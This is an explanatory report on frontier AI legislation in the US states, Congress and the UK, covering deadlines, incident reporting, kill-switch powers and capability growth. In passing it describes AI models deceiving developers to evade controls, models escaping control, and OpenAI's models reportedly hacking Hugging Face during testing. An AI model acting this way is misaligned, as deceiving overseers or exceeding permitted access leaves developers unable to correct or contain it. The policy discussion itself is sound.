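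The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies that break the rules, and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and that most of the measures would start after 18 months.

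A delay of that length makes sense for evaluators, whom the government would have to recruit and train. It makes much less sense for a power to stop a dangerous model, because using that power takes few staff. If Congress passed the act on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029. Agencies working at their usual speed would probably issue the FRONTIER rules at about the same time, so the longer date may simply be more realistic.

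All three proposals face an earlier deadline, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

### An end date for overriding state laws

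Republican leaders and AI companies have also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee drafted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and tied it to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have overridden state laws on AI development for a shorter period of three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States would have regained their powers if Congress then did nothing, so this sunset clause would have favoured safeguards. But developers would have been well organised to seek a renewal, and for three years states could not have responded to a new danger in how companies developed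 AI.

The July bill would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three main proposals, including the one Jacobs described as "a floor – not a ceiling", would override stronger state laws, so none needed an end date for doing so.

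### What California and New York require

The state laws that Congress might have overridden mostly require disclosure. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), legislators turned from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws centered on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

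California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

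State officials have their own yearly duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

These definitions need regular review because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation. A model trained just below the threshold may soon do what only models above it could do when the law passed. But the department can only recommend changes. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old definitions would apply until 2028 even if legislators acted promptly on the first review.

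By early December 2026 the law had mainly produced the companies' own documents. Anthropic, for example, published its framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will have little idea how many the office has received until the first summary appears. That summary will be worth reading closely because, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

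New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with the wording of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The version she and legislators agreed on takes much from SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish a yearly report. The first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet had to produce anything.

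Massachusetts may go further. In July, its Senate voted for a provision under which developers of the most capable models would have to let outside evaluators check them for catastrophic risks. The House version of the same economic development bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July. If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, the legislature discards the bill, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. This automatic consequence favours opponents of testing, who can defeat the provision by waiting.

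### Britain's AI bill without a date

The UK government has no legal deadline for regulating frontier AI. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, ministers promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. They have not introduced a bill in the 28 months since, and they never set a date for doing so.

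In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses, asked for the bill. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the existing law "patchy and confused" and called for a new regulator. British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release, and developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. The committee wanted to require advance approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights and to ban some uses. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the ban would also cover very powerful systems that risked widespread harm, including those able to escape human control. The committee preferred to put broad principles in the act and the details in codes of practice, which officials can update faster.

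By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, which made this reply due by 14 November. No statute requires it, and a committee that gets no answer can only complain, question ministers or ask for a debate. Governments usually reply, though sometimes late. The reply to the Lords committee on AI and copyright, for example, came nine days late. *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November, is due a reply in January 2027.

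The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has already shown how he would answer the main recommendation. On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for this order because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but it makes the bill wait for an agreement that other governments may never sign.

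The table sets out the main duties in these laws and proposals.

| Text | Who must act | By when | Who checks | If they miss the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | New under secretary writes three sets of rules | 180 days | Congress, and courts if someone affected sues | Possible court order |
| MONITOR Act | Developer gets approval for an advanced model | Before release | Regulator in the Commerce Department | No lawful release |
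| SAFE AI Act draft | Government starts most of the measures | 18 months | Congress | Congress can press officials or postpone |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Congress renews the override of state laws | Three years | State legislatures | States can regulate again |
| SB 53, California | Developers report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services | Penalty of up to $1 million |
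| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services summarises incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor | Nothing automatic |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology reviews definitions | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature | Old definitions continue |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers report incidents | 72 hours | New state office | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act | New state office reports | Yearly | Legislature and public | Nothing automatic |
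| UK committee reports | Government replies | Two months, by convention | The committee | Criticism |
| Promised UK bill | Ministers introduce it | No date | Parliament | Nothing |

The laws and bills in the table give developers the shortest deadlines and the clearest penalties. Officials get more time, and usually nothing happens to them if they are late.

### What can change in 18 months

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can finish. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second estimate had a very wide margin of error because few of METR's tasks take that long, but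 the rise was clearly large.

METR had earlier found that the figure doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The table shows how much it would grow during legal deadlines of different lengths, at that older rate and at a rate of tenfold a year.

| Length of the duty | At the 2019–2025 pace | At the 2025–2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
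| 18 months | 6 times | 32 times |

A model that can handle tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous, and nobody knows how long the faster pace will last. But even at the slower pace, a report on the risks of current models would be out of date by the time it was published if officials took 18 months to write it. The British human rights committee published its report 14 months after launching its inquiry, which is longer than the gap between the two Claude models.

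Duties to describe the technology go out of date fastest. A rule that an outside body must test each new model before release goes out of date more slowly, because the testers can change their tests without new legislation. California's definitions fall in between, because the yearly review can catch an obsolete threshold, but changing the law then takes another year or so.

### Duties that start with an event

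Some legislators want duties to begin when a specified event occurs instead of on a fixed date. The incident rules in California and New York work this way, and the July FRONTIER bill contains a federal equivalent. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

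Small differences in wording determine what companies have to report. The state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, while the June federal draft did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws also cover deception that causes no such harm. The June draft left deception out, and the July bill added it. OpenAI's models caused no apparent injuries when they hacked Hugging Face in July, so whether California's wording required OpenAI to report the breach may depend on whether the models had deceived the company. Under the July bill, loss of control would probably have been enough to require a report.

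Other proposals attach stronger consequences to an event or a dangerous capability:

- A House bill of June 2026 would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a model it judged too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to obey, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).
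- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It would not itself trigger any restriction, but its measurements could support one.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, also includes a trigger. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress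 a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That depends on which existing powers the bill would displace, but the threshold is certainly hard to meet, because officials would have to show that a harm was close and very large before it had happened. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

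The 72-hour limit has the same flaw as the Pentagon's duty to brief Congress on its assessments of AI models. The 72 hours start when the evaluators finish, so an evaluator who finds something alarming in the first week of a three-month assessment could wait until three days after the assessment ends to report it.

The main objection to event triggers is that, unlike a calendar date, they depend on somebody declaring that the event has happened. A developer that loses control of a model has to recognise this, decide that it meets the legal definition and report it, knowing that the report may bring a penalty or a shutdown. Government powers have a similar weakness. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to Homeland Security, and the TikTok case showed how easily an administration can decline to use a power that Congress wanted it to use.

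One response is to let more people report dangers. California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, and Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. Insiders would see problems that a yearly report would miss, but they would still need a definition clear enough to recognise a reportable event.

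Legislators can also choose a trigger that needs no judgement, such as a model's release, which is public and so hard to dispute. SB 53 already requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. But the Hugging Face breach happened during testing, before any release. California partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office reads them.
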